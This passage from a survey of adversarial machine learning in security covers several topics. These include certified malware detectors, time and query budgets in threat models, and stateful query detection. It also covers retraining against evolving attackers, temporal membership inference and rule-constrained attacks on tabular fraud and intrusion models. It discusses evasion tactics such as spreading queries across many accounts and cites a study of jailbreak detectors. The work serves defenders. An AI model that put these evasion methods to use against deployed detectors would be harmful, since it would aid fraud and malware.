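With the 40 features, the monotonic network's proof comes with a much lower AUC, 69.0% against 89.9% for an ordinary network without a proof. Both networks withstood every attack, so the attacks were too weak to show whether the proof justifies the lower AUC, since its benefit is that it also covers attacks nobody tried. The monotonic network did worse than the ordinary one with the EMBER features, many of which an attacker can lower, so a monotonic classifier offers no protection without monotonic features. Gimenez and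 colleagues consider the random forest with the 40 features the best compromise, although it isn't certified.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "certified" may suggest, because it covers only programs that the attacker derives from one the detector already flags. If the detector misses many malicious programs, the attacker has many others to start from, and the guarantee does not cover new malware that the detector has never flagged. Pierazzi and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier monotonic detectors, which is that an attacker could insert as little malicious code as possible into a harmless app. The proof rules this out only if the detector would flag some simpler program that the attacker could turn into the finished one through permitted edits.

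Above all, the guarantee depends on $M$. If the attacker can make an edit outside $M$ that lowers a feature, the proof no longer applies, just as the necessary condition fails when $\Omega$ is too narrow. Gimenez and colleagues assume an attacker without the source code, which is realistic for criminals who rent finished malware but not for the people who write it. They also assume that the defender keeps $M$ up to date. If a tool that removes imports from finished programs became widely available, the detector would lose its guarantee even though the detector itself hadn't changed.

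## How time and attack cost can be written into a threat model

The problem-space constraints describe an attacker at a single moment. They leave out when the attacker can start, how many attempts the attacker has the resources to make, and whether the defender will have replaced the detector by the time an attempt succeeds.

### Where time enters

Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every Monday on the payments that customers have reported. A fraudster who wants to poison the training data has to act before a Monday, while one who wants to evade the new model can only start afterwards. If a fraudster needs 50 test payments to learn which amounts go through, and can risk ten a day, the attack lasts five days and the bank may retrain the model before it ends. The bank may also learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains a month later, so Monday's training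 data will not include last week's fraud as a known case, however often the bank retrains.

Some researchers have put the defender's reaction time into the definition of robustness. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a goal called continual adaptive robustness. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender has discovered by time $t$, and let $L(h_t, t)$ be the average loss of the current model $h_t$ when each input suffers the most damaging attack in $K(t)$. The defender has to achieve

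$$L(h_t, t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if the defender discovered an attack less than } \Delta t \text{ ago} \\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta_{\text{known}}$ is the smaller limit. The model may therefore do worse for a grace period $\Delta t$ after each discovery, but then has to recover. In experiments on images, Dai and colleagues trained a model for 100 passes through the data and adapted it to each new attack in 10. Adapting it in the simplest way made it weaker against older attacks, and they reduced this loss by penalising large changes in the model's output under attack. The definition has one gap that matters for security: the clock starts when the defender discovers an attack, so it places no limit on the harm done by an attacker who keeps a method secret for a year.

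Late labels limit how quickly a defender can recover. *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues), the report of a 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a talk by Pierazzi that describes labelling in security as extremely costly. A detector can quarantine the samples it is least sure about, but this has drawbacks too. It can also retrain on its own verdicts instead of waiting for human labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested this on a detector for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. When retrained weekly on its own labels, the detector was as accurate as one retrained on human labels. With monthly retraining, its detection rate fell to 95.6% at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while the version with human labels kept its original performance. A defender who relies on the model's own labels may therefore have to retrain more often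 to make up for errors in those labels.

The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. A company that ships a detector to its customers and updates it once a year moves first, because malware authors can study it for months. A company that retrains every night on the day's attacks mostly responds to what attackers have already done. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that how often each side updates can determine which of them leads. It also finds that when people adapt to a classifier that judges them, both sides can do better if the people lead. I would not apply that finding to malware, where the two sides have much less to gain together. The result also covers only simple linear models and people who adapt at a fixed pace, whereas an attacker can choose to wait.

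### A time budget for poisoning

Defences against poisoning usually assume a limit on the number of training samples an attacker controls. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that this limit is often 0.1% of the data or less, and that attackers can exceed it cheaply by posting more pages or opening more accounts. Their threat model limits the attacker's time instead.

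In one threat model, every training sample has the form $(x, y, t)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ its label and $t$ its birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. The attacker can insert and remove any number of samples but can't set birth dates directly. An attacker who is active from March to May can therefore affect only samples with birth dates in those months. The attacker still has some control over dates, because they choose when to submit a sample and may be able to block someone else's upload and resubmit it later.

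If $D_{\text{poison}}$ contains every sample that the attacker inserted or removed, and data collection ends at $t_{\text{end}}$, the attack has two measurements:

$$\tau_{\text{earliness}} = t_{\text{end}} - \min_{(x,y,t) \in D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1$$

$$\tau_{\text{duration}} = \max_{(x,y,t) \in D_{\text{poison}}} t \;-\; \min_{(x,y,t) \in D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1$$

Earliness is how long before the end of data collection an attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. A model is temporally robust on a given input if no attack within a stated limit on earliness or duration can change its answer, no matter how many samples the attack involves.

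The defence that Wang and Feizi propose, temporal aggregation, is a vote. The defender divides time into periods, such as months, and at the end of each one trains a classifier on the data from the latest $n$ periods. The latest $k$ classifiers then vote on each new input:

$$\arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i} \mathbf{1}[f_j(x) = y]$$

Here $i$ is the current period, $f_j$ is the classifier trained at the end of period $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attack of earliness $\tau$ can affect only the latest $\tau$ classifiers. An attack of duration $\tau$ can affect at most $\tau + n - 1$ consecutive classifiers, because each period's data is used to train $n$ of them. To check an answer, the defender assumes the worst case, in which every classifier the attack could affect switches to the same wrong label. If the original label still wins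 for every possible timing of the attack, the answer is provably safe.

Suppose a malware detector learns from one calendar year of samples, 1,000 a month, and an attacker is active only in September. The duration is 1 month and the earliness is $12 - 9 + 1 = 4$ months. With $n = 1$ and $k = 12$, each month has its own classifier. For one program, the 4 classifiers from January to April vote "harmless" and the 8 from May to December vote "malicious". The attacker can change at most one vote, which would leave the result at 7 to 5 for "malicious", so the detector still flags the program whether the attacker submitted ten samples or replaced the whole month's data.

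A defence that allows for 0.1% poisoned samples covers 12 of the 12,000, so its guarantee no longer holds if the September attacker submits 13. An attacker who submits one sample a month all year stays within that budget, even though the attack lasts 12 months and could in principle influence every vote. Because an attack can stay within either budget while exceeding the other, the choice between them should depend on whether the attacker is more likely to run short of samples or of time. Wang and Feizi note that a defender can use both, since temporal aggregation with a small $n$ also limits how many votes a given number of samples can change.

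The details of the time budget matter too. If the defender knows only that the attack started in September or later, the attacker might control four votes, and the result could become 4 to 8. If each classifier learns from three months of data, the September samples go into three classifiers, and the result could become 5 to 7. In either case, the proof no longer covers this program.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on news headlines rather than malware, predicting which of 41 sections each of 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 appeared in. With $n = 1$ and $k = 24$, the method was provably robust on a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months in advance, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly from the baseline, which was itself only 54.09%. Using more classifiers reduces the attacker's share of the votes, but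 it also adds votes from classifiers trained on older data, which could lower accuracy more in a field where the data change faster.

A malware detector would also need birth dates that the attacker can't forge. The date on which the defender first received a file is safer than the date stored inside it, which the file's author can change. Wang and Feizi suggest using the date of first sight when data arrive continuously. The time budget also needs evidence, because someone who has been submitting files to a public collection for years has no useful limit on duration.

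### What an attack costs

A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar tried to agree on how to measure the budget of an evasion attack. Its members, Laskov, Carlini, Freeman, Roundy and Brendel, came from universities, Google, Facebook and the antivirus company NortonLifeLock. They argued that whether an attacker with black-box access can succeed within a limited time or budget matters more in practice than whether one with unlimited time and full knowledge of the model can. If the budget has no limit, an attacker can send enough queries to reconstruct the model and then attack the copy with white-box methods.

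The simplest measure on their list is the number of queries needed to fool the model. An attacker can also use computation in place of queries, for instance by planning the attack on their own substitute model. Defending can also take extra computation, such as running the model several times on noisy copies of each input. Other entries describe how much of the model's output the attacker sees, how far the attacker may alter the input, and how many accounts the attacker needs. They also asked whether anyone could prove a minimum cost for a successful attack, and left the question open.

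The attacker's goal affects which statistic to report. The mean or median effort across films is informative if the attacker wants to upload one particular pirated film, because they can't switch to an easier one. An attacker who wants to post any nude image can choose the easiest, so the report should give a figure near the bottom of the range. Suppose an attacker has ten malicious programs, nine of which need 2,000 queries each and one of which needs 50. The median is 2,000, but an attacker who can use any of the ten can try 50 queries on each and will succeed within 500, even without knowing which program is the easy one.

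The group concluded that no single measure suits every case, but agreed that the average or median number of queries for a given input would be useful in most. They favoured it because the other attack costs are hard to quantify. The query count is a reasonable basis for comparing attacks in a laboratory, but it has to be combined with a rate and a schedule before it is much use for assessing a deployed system.

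Suppose an attack needs 2,000 queries, each account may send 100 a day, and the defender retrains the model at the end of every seventh day. The attack starts just after a retraining.

| Accounts | Queries per day | Time needed | Retrainings during the attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 20 days | 2 |
| 3 | 300 | 7 days | 0 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1 day | 0 |

An attack of $Q$ queries takes $Q/(ra)$ days with $a$ accounts, each sending $r$ queries a day. If an attack from one account spans three successive versions of the model, what worked on the first version may not work on the third. With three accounts, the attacker could finish before the model changes.

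The defender might cut the limit to 10 queries a day. One account would then need 200 days, but 29 accounts would still finish within the week. If a new account costs a dollar, the stricter limit costs the attacker $26 more, and it inconveniences honest customers who have many files to check. If each account requires a signed contract with a company, the same limit might stop the attack. The protection a rate limit gives therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open another account. The Dagstuhl group similarly concluded that this kind of defence reduces to the familiar problem of fake accounts.

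Retraining may also protect less than the table suggests. If the new model closely resembles the old one, the attacker can still use most of what they learned from the earlier queries.

A plain count also treats every query as equally risky for the attacker. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that this is rarely true of security systems, where a flagged query may trigger further checks but a harmless-looking one attracts no attention. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists rate limits, block lists and human review among the consequences of being flagged. Even the stealthiest attacks still need a few hundred flagged queries, which the paper argues is plenty to alert a defender.

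Unflagged queries also cost an attacker money and time. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that earlier stealthy attacks made millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If a flagged query costs the attacker a dollar and an unflagged one a hundredth of a cent, then 100 flagged queries cost $100 and 2 million unflagged ones cost $200. At 100 queries per account per day, those 2 million would also occupy 20,000 accounts for a day. A threat model should therefore set separate limits for flagged and unflagged queries.

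### Watching the sequence of queries

Sending many queries may reveal an attack, because many black-box attacks make small changes to the same input and observe the results. Defenders can check for this pattern with stateful detection. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes the original version, in which the defender stores a user's last $k$ queries and raises an alarm if the average distance between the next query and the stored ones falls below a threshold.

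An attacker with several accounts can spread the queries out so that no account's history looks suspicious. Blacklight, a later system for images, therefore compares each query with a database of everyone's past queries. To do this quickly, it stores short codes computed from parts of each image and looks for matching codes. The attacker no longer benefits from opening more accounts, but can still benefit from finding image changes that alter the codes.

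Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, demonstrated such an attack on Blacklight. Their own system adds secret randomness to the comparison so that an attacker can't work out which changes will avoid detection. It also examines the model's outputs over time, because a check on similarity alone may mistake a surveillance camera's many similar frames for an attack. An attacker, unlike a camera, chooses each input according to the model's last answer, which leaves a correlation between successive outputs. The system detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method.

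A false alarm rate of six per cent may still be too high for a busy service. One that checks 10,000 harmless sequences a day could raise as many as 600 false alarms.

These systems also depend on what counts as similar in an image. Rashid and Such (2023) found that stateful defences from other fields worked much less well for malware detectors, because attackers produce adversarial examples differently for malware. This is to be expected if a malware author can make large changes between queries and keep the program working. Their own system, *MalProtect*, combines several signs of an attack instead, and reduced the evasion rate by more than 80% for both Android and Windows malware. But no system that tracks queries can detect testing done elsewhere, such as on a substitute model or on the attacker's own copy of the product.

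### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

A defender can also rehearse the contest before deployment by attacking the detector, retraining it on the successful attacks, and attacking it again. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, did this because slow and expensive retraining gives attackers a period in which to exploit an outdated model. They express the defender's problem as

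$$\min_{w} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(z,y) \in D} L\big(f_w(z^*_w), y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad z^*_w \in \arg\max_{z' \in \Phi(z)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_w(z'), y\big)$$

The defender moves first, choosing the detector's parameters $w$ with the attacker's response in mind. For each program $z$, the attacker sees the resulting detector and picks the working variant $z^*_w$ that is most likely to evade it. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so Jurečková and colleagues approximate the solution by alternating between the two sides and keeping every successful attack in the training data.

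The attack used MAB-malware, a program that tries edits to Windows malware, learns which tend to work, and then removes any that are unnecessary. The table gives the share of malicious test programs that evaded each detector, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

| Malware family | No training on attacks | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mokes | 95.83% (16) | 6.25% (932) | 0% |
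| DCRat | 96.00% (16) | 90.00% (60) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% (31) | 45.28% (80) | 1.89% (3,118) |

One round of retraining almost solved the problem for Mokes but did very little for DCRat. The number of successful attacks didn't always fall steadily. For Strab, it was 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 in successive rounds, so a defender who stopped at 25 would have been overconfident.

The samples were small, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless programs per family. The 1.89% figure matches one success in 53, so the average of 3,118 queries may describe a single program. At 100 queries a day, one account would have needed about a month for that program. More importantly, the same attack program, MAB-malware, was used for both the training attacks and the final test. The zeros show that the detector had learned to resist MAB-malware, but a different attacker might still get through.

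Experiments in other fields give reason for caution, because detectors trained against adapting attackers could still be evaded. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trained detectors of online influence campaigns in a repeated game, then froze them and trained new attackers against each one. The best detector still missed 18% to 23% of the new attackers' activity. A detector trained against only one type of attacker missed 31% when the new attacker started from that type and 64% when it started from another. In *NetGuise* (2026), a program disguised network traffic to get past a censor's classifier, and both sides retrained in rounds. Evasion became harder, but 43.5% of attempts still succeeded in round four.

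A defender also has to continue this training after deployment. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors over three years and found that updating a hardened detector for concept drift alone made it easier to attack.

### An attack that needs the model to change

Retraining also gives an attacker a series of model versions to compare. In a membership inference attack, which violates privacy, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this to temporal membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out when the record entered and left the training data. This attack only makes sense against a model that changes. The dates themselves can be sensitive. In one of the paper's examples, an online service trains on its users' recent queries. Someone who is ill asks many questions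 about health, stops after recovering, and later has the questions removed. The entry and exit dates then reveal roughly when the person was ill.

In their threat model, the attacker has black-box access to every version of the model, and each version returns its probabilities for the possible labels. The attacker also has the record in question and other data to practise on, which needn't resemble the real training data. They don't know the model's design or how the provider updates it, and they can't influence the updates. Access to old versions is plausible because some commercial providers let customers choose between dated versions of a model.

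The attack, TMIA, depends on how the model's confidence in the record's correct label changes over time. In a preliminary test, confidence rose and soon settled after the record entered the training data, but kept fluctuating after the record was removed. A sudden change between two versions of the model is therefore weak evidence that the record was added or removed, because equally large changes can occur when it was not.

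To learn the pattern, the attacker trains a substitute model and updates it many times, adding and removing known records. This produces confidence histories with known entry and exit dates. The attacker uses them to train a second network, which labels each update as an entry, an exit or neither, based on a few model versions before and after it. The attacker then pairs entries with exits so that no record exits before it enters.

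Fu and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In their worked example, a record belongs to versions 1–4 and 6–8, and the attacker names versions 1, 2 and 5–8. Five of the six named versions are correct (precision), and five of the seven true versions are found (recall), so the F1 score is about 77%. TMIA scored between 83% and 92% over 80 updates to three small language models, while an existing attack applied to each version separately scored 65% to 83%. On image classifiers, TMIA scored between 71% and 81% over 60 updates.

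The attack probably looks stronger in this experiment than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the models had memorised much of their training data. One language model was right on 99% of its training examples but only 43% of new ones, and such a gap makes training records easier to recognise. Second, every record in the evaluation had been in the training data at some point, so the scores measure how well the attacker can date a record that the model used, but not how often the attack would assign a date to one it never used.

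Returning only the label, without probabilities, reduced the attack's score on that language model only from 91% to 88%. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, reduced it to 17% at the strictest setting, but accuracy on new examples fell from 43% to 38%. On an image classifier, the same setting reduced accuracy from 72% to 41%. Randomly switching off half the units in certain layers of the classifier, during both training and use, reduced the attack's score from 78% to 61% and hardly changed accuracy.

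Limiting access to old versions also weakens the attack. In a separate test on the language model, the attack scored 90% with every version available, 73% with a random half and 48% with a quarter. If a provider withdraws each version when it releases the next, the attacker has to query every version while it is still in service. A threat model for a regularly updated system should therefore specify how long old versions remain available.

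## Experiments with rules on which features can change

Many detectors in security and finance classify rows of a table. Each row describes a network connection, a loan application or a card payment, and each column is a feature. Researchers can rarely attack a live bank or network, so in most experiments they alter the rows directly and set rules that allow only the changes a real attacker could make. These rules are a practical version of $\Omega$, the limits on feature changes in the formal theory.

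### What the rules look like

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, distinguish four types of rule. A rule can prevent a feature from changing, limit its range, specify its type (a whole number, for instance), or relate it to other features.

Loan applicants choose how much to borrow and state their own income, but they can't edit their credit bureau record, so an attack has to leave that record unchanged. Similarly, an intruder usually can't control how long packets take to reach the victim's machine and return.

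Some fields can only increase. An intruder can send extra packets but can't leave out the ones that carry out the attack. The number of past payments on an account can rise but not fall. The notation of Simonetto and colleagues can refer to the original record, so it can express this rule as $f \ge f_0$, where $f_0$ is the field's value before the attack.

Other fields have to agree with one another. If a detector records the number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection, then the number of bytes must equal the other two multiplied together. For a loan of $L$ at a monthly interest rate $r$ over $t$ months, the fields must satisfy

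$$\text{instalment} = L \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

Most models need numbers, so a table usually has one column for each possible value of a category. The column that applies must contain a 1, and the others must contain a 0. This is called one-hot encoding.

Suppose someone applies for \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, which makes the instalment \$332.14. An image-style attack changes every number slightly:

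| Field | Before | After | Problem |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Loan amount | \$10,000 | \$9,500 | None by itself |
| Monthly instalment | \$332.14 | \$340.00 | The formula now gives \$315.54 |
| Term is 36 months | 1 | 0.9 | A loan has only one term |
| Term is 60 months | 0 | 0.1 | A loan has only one term |
| Open accounts | 8 | 8.4 | Not a whole number |
| All accounts | 9 | 8.2 | Fewer than the open accounts |
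| Credit score | 640 | 643 | The applicant can't edit it |

The model can still calculate a score for this row, and the score may be good enough for a loan. But nobody could submit such an application, and a simple check would reject it before it reached the model.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) tested whether rules like these make a detector harder to attack. They used two public collections of labelled network connections, NSL-KDD (41 features) and UNSW-NB15 (48 features). They trained small neural networks to tell normal traffic from several kinds of attack, reaching about 77% accuracy on NSL-KDD and about 75% on UNSW-NB15. The attacker had white-box access and wanted malicious connections to pass as normal.

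To find rules, they took the network protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) as the main feature, and allowed another feature to occur with a protocol if at least one training record contained both. On NSL-KDD, with one-hot encoding, this allowed 112 features for TCP connections but only 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP.

The attack program changes the most influential feature, repairs the record, and repeats. In the paper's example, it starts with a UDP connection that uses the file-transfer service TFTP and changes the service to FTP. FTP requires TCP, so the program also changes the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that doesn't apply to TCP to 0. The features changed by these repairs are side-effect features, although the program edits a row of numbers, not real traffic.

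The attack caused misclassification in more than 95% of cases, about as often as on images, where no such rules applied. Against one of the NSL-KDD models, it succeeded on 99% to 100% of the connections in each attack class and changed about four features on average. It often set the service to IRC, a chat system, and raised a count of file accesses, because both were typical of normal traffic in the training data.

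Sheatsley and colleagues then restricted the attacker to a random selection of NSL-KDD features. The attack's success rate began to fall significantly when the selection was down to about 12 features, but it was still just under 50% with five. They concluded that the rules did not appear to make the detectors robust.

A year later, a team with the same lead author reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned much more detailed rules with Valiant's algorithm, a method from learning theory. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks, so it needs no examples of invalid records.

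Suppose the data contain four connections: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP, and NTP over UDP. The table shows what happens to some of the candidate rules.

| Candidate rule | Record that breaks it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP | None | Yes |
| The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS | None | Yes |
| The protocol is TCP, or the service is NTP | DNS over UDP | No |
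| The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH | DNS over TCP | No |

Together, the two surviving rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, and allow all four combinations in the data.

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore cut NSL-KDD to 11 features, which reduced the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%, and used 10 features for a second dataset, of phishing and legitimate websites. The most detailed rules allow only the training records themselves, so the researchers chose the loosest kind, in which each part of a rule names a single value. In the example above, no rule of that kind would survive. On the real data, 5,330 rules survived for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing.

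To try to preserve the attack's behaviour, they also limited each feature to the range observed for that class of attack. For instance, an altered denial-of-service attack still needed a packet rate typical of such attacks.

They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack on images. Up to 82% of its adversarial examples broke the learned rules. A solver tried to repair each invalid example by changing up to a fifth of its features. Enforcing the rules this way raised model accuracy under attack by up to 34%, with the largest gain on phishing sites.

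Much of the disagreement comes from which program applied the rules, and when. The 2020 attack program applied them after every change and could switch to another protocol if that helped. In 2021, a solver applied the learned rules only after PGD had finished, and any example it couldn't repair counted as correctly classified. This happened to about 40% of PGD's phishing examples, so at least part of the gain reflects how poorly PGD suits this kind of data. Sheatsley and colleagues also built an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, nearly 60% of PGD's examples broke the rules, compared with at most 10% of the new attack's, almost all of which the solver could repair.

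The attackers also had more freedom under the 2020 rules, which linked only the protocol to other features and left dozens of features open to change. Under the 2021 rules, there were only 10 or 11 features, all linked to one another.

The two studies also used "rule" for restrictions that would work differently in practice. Nobody can complete an FTP session over UDP, so this rule restricts every attacker without any effort by the defender. A pattern learned from past records restricts an attacker only if the defender installs a filter that enforces it, and such a filter can reject legitimate traffic. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the NSL-KDD training data alone, 1.7% of the genuine test records broke them. Learned rules can also go out of date, for example when a service begins to support another protocol. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that defenders treat a rise in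 violations as a sign of concept drift.

### The same model under different procedures

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of handling the rules while keeping everything else fixed, including the neural networks attacked and the limit on the size of the change. In one procedure, the attack ran freely and a filter then discarded the invalid records. In another, the program repaired the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the loan instalment or by turning a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard back into one or the other. A further version also froze the fields that an attacker can't control. The table gives the number of valid records whose predictions changed, averaged over three runs.

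| Data | Filter afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair and freeze fields |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending Club (loan defaults) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club data, discarding invalid records after the attack would have left almost no successful attacks, even though thousands of valid records could fool the model. A low count after filtering may only mean that the attack program is bad at producing valid records. The same caution applies to the gains from repairing PGD's examples in 2021.

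Freezing fields made the attack on Lending Club more successful. The published rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the freeze, but without it about a quarter of those records broke some other rule, while with it all of them were valid. The fields that a borrower controls were therefore enough for the attack. On IEEE-CIS, the frozen fields included most of what the model relied on, and the attack nearly stopped working. The protection that fixed fields give depends on whether the model relies on them.

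The Lending Club figure may overstate the danger. It counts every changed prediction, so it may include good borrowers whom the attack made look risky, a result no borrower would want. The model was also weak. Its PR-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks the defaulting loans above the others, was 0.308 without an attack, compared with about 0.2 for random guessing. Small changes might flip fewer predictions of a better model. Zeng and colleagues also point out that their limit on the size of a change does not measure what the change would cost a fraudster.

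### Better attacks and larger benchmarks

Weak attack programs have misled researchers about tabular models. CPGD, an older attack, follows the gradient and subtracts a penalty for each broken rule, but it often fails to find a record that both fools the model and satisfies the rules. Simonetto and colleagues replaced it with CAPGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, also tries a random starting point, and after each step recalculates any field that a formula determines.

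They then combined CAPGD with MOEVA to make an attack called CAA. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that breeds altered records and selects them by how badly the model errs, how small the change is and how few rules they break. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA in *TabularBench* to test more than 200 models on five tasks. The table gives the accuracy of three ordinarily trained neural networks, and its CAA figures come from *TabularBench*.

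| Network and task | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RLN, loan applications | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer, phishing addresses | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| TabNet, botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

On the botnet data, which have 360 rules, neither gradient attack ever fooled TabNet, but the genetic search found valid adversarial examples. The failure of the gradient attacks is therefore not evidence that the rules made TabNet robust. Results from before 2024 that rest on gradient attacks alone, including the 2021 gains, are best read as showing only what those attacks could do.

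Accuracy on normal data was a poor predictor of robustness. On loan applications, the five types of network in the benchmark were 66% to 70% accurate without an attack, but 0% to 54% accurate under CAA. Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked examples, raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack on this task from 7.9% to 70.3%. Another network, VIME, improved only from 2.4% to 10.4%.

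Simonetto and colleagues also compared attacks that obeyed the rules with attacks that ignored them. For ordinarily trained models, robustness to one kind was unrelated to robustness to the other, so a defender who tested without the rules could choose the wrong model. FraudBench found a similar problem on the IEEE-CIS payments. A neural network ranked first and XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, ranked last when invalid records counted, but they swapped places when those records were filtered out.

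*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes another recent tool, AURORA, which gives unrealistic examples less weight instead of discarding them. AURORA measures how far each example has moved from the original record and compares that distance with a threshold calculated from the data. An example within the threshold counts fully, one at twice the threshold counts for a tenth, and more distant ones count for even less. Invalid category values, such as a card with two types, add a penalty to the distance.

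This gives a convenient single score, but the weighting doesn't match how a real system would treat an invalid record. The penalty applies only beyond the threshold, so an impossible record close to the original still counts fully, although a validity check would reject it at any distance. AURORA's list of invalid cases also covers only categories, so a loan with the wrong instalment would not be penalised.

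### Training on impossible examples

Realistic attacks are slow to run and difficult to build, so defenders would save a lot of work if training on unrealistic examples protected a model just as well. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) tested this on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For malware, PGD produced an example in 0.002 seconds, while the realistic attack, AIMED, took 45 seconds because it edits a program and runs it to check that it still works.

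For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one inserted wrong characters. A spelling checker undid 87.4% of the successful unrealistic examples but only 7.31% of the realistic ones. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes related features together so they stay consistent. For both botnets and malware, the unrealistic attack was PGD. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack after each kind of training.

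| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet detection, partial protection for text and almost none for malware detection. Using four times as many examples made no difference for malware detection, and four times as much training on misspelled text never matched the original training on synonyms.

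Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the two kinds of example lie in feature space. For botnets, PGD and FENCE moved records in nearly the same direction, and both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A model that learned to resist one attack therefore also resisted the other, although every PGD example broke the rules. For malware, the directions differed, and AIMED's average change was about 42 times the distance from the original program to the nearest correctly classified harmless one, while PGD's was 0.02 times that distance.

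Using examples that obeyed the rules made little difference to this result. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the malware detector on examples from a version of MOEVA, all of which satisfied the written rules. Accuracy against AIMED was 75.75%, slightly lower than with no such training. Examples apparently have to resemble what attackers produce to be useful for training, and satisfying the rules does not guarantee that they do.

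In the malware comparison, the detector was a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the forest learned from examples that PGD produced against a separate neural network. This weakens the comparison, because examples aimed at the forest itself might have helped more. The 100% botnet result is also limited, because FENCE was the only realistic attack in that test.

### Valid rows and working attacks

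Written rules can still allow rows that correspond to no real object. For example, Dyrmishi and colleagues used a malware rule that the imported functions marked in a row can't outnumber the program's total imports. A row can satisfy this rule even if no working program has that combination of imports.

Experiments on rows of feature values can also miss attacks that work on real objects. *TabularBench* includes a malware task based on data that Dyrmishi and colleagues prepared, with 24,222 features and seven rules. CAA lowered the accuracy of the five ordinarily trained networks by at most two percentage points, and Simonetto and colleagues described the malware models as completely robust. AIMED, which edits actual programs, evaded the random forest with about 24% of the malware that the forest had originally detected. The comparison isn't exact because the models differ. But CAA could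 only change features within a fixed distance in feature space, and AIMED's programs moved much further than the feature-space attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested. A high score under feature rules is therefore weak evidence that a detector will withstand attackers who edit programs.

These experiments also can't establish that an altered attack still works. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't replay their altered connections to find out, because NSL-KDD derives from a 1999 collection and the same traffic would behave differently on modern machines. They argued that an attacker could leave the essential features alone and change others, which is why they tested random selections of features. But the average success rate over random selections doesn't show whether this would work for a particular attack, because the features that an attack needs are not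 a random selection. For example, a packet flood needs a high packet rate, so if it passes as normal only at a low rate, the attacker can't evade the detector and still flood the target.

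## Experiments that alter working malicious programs

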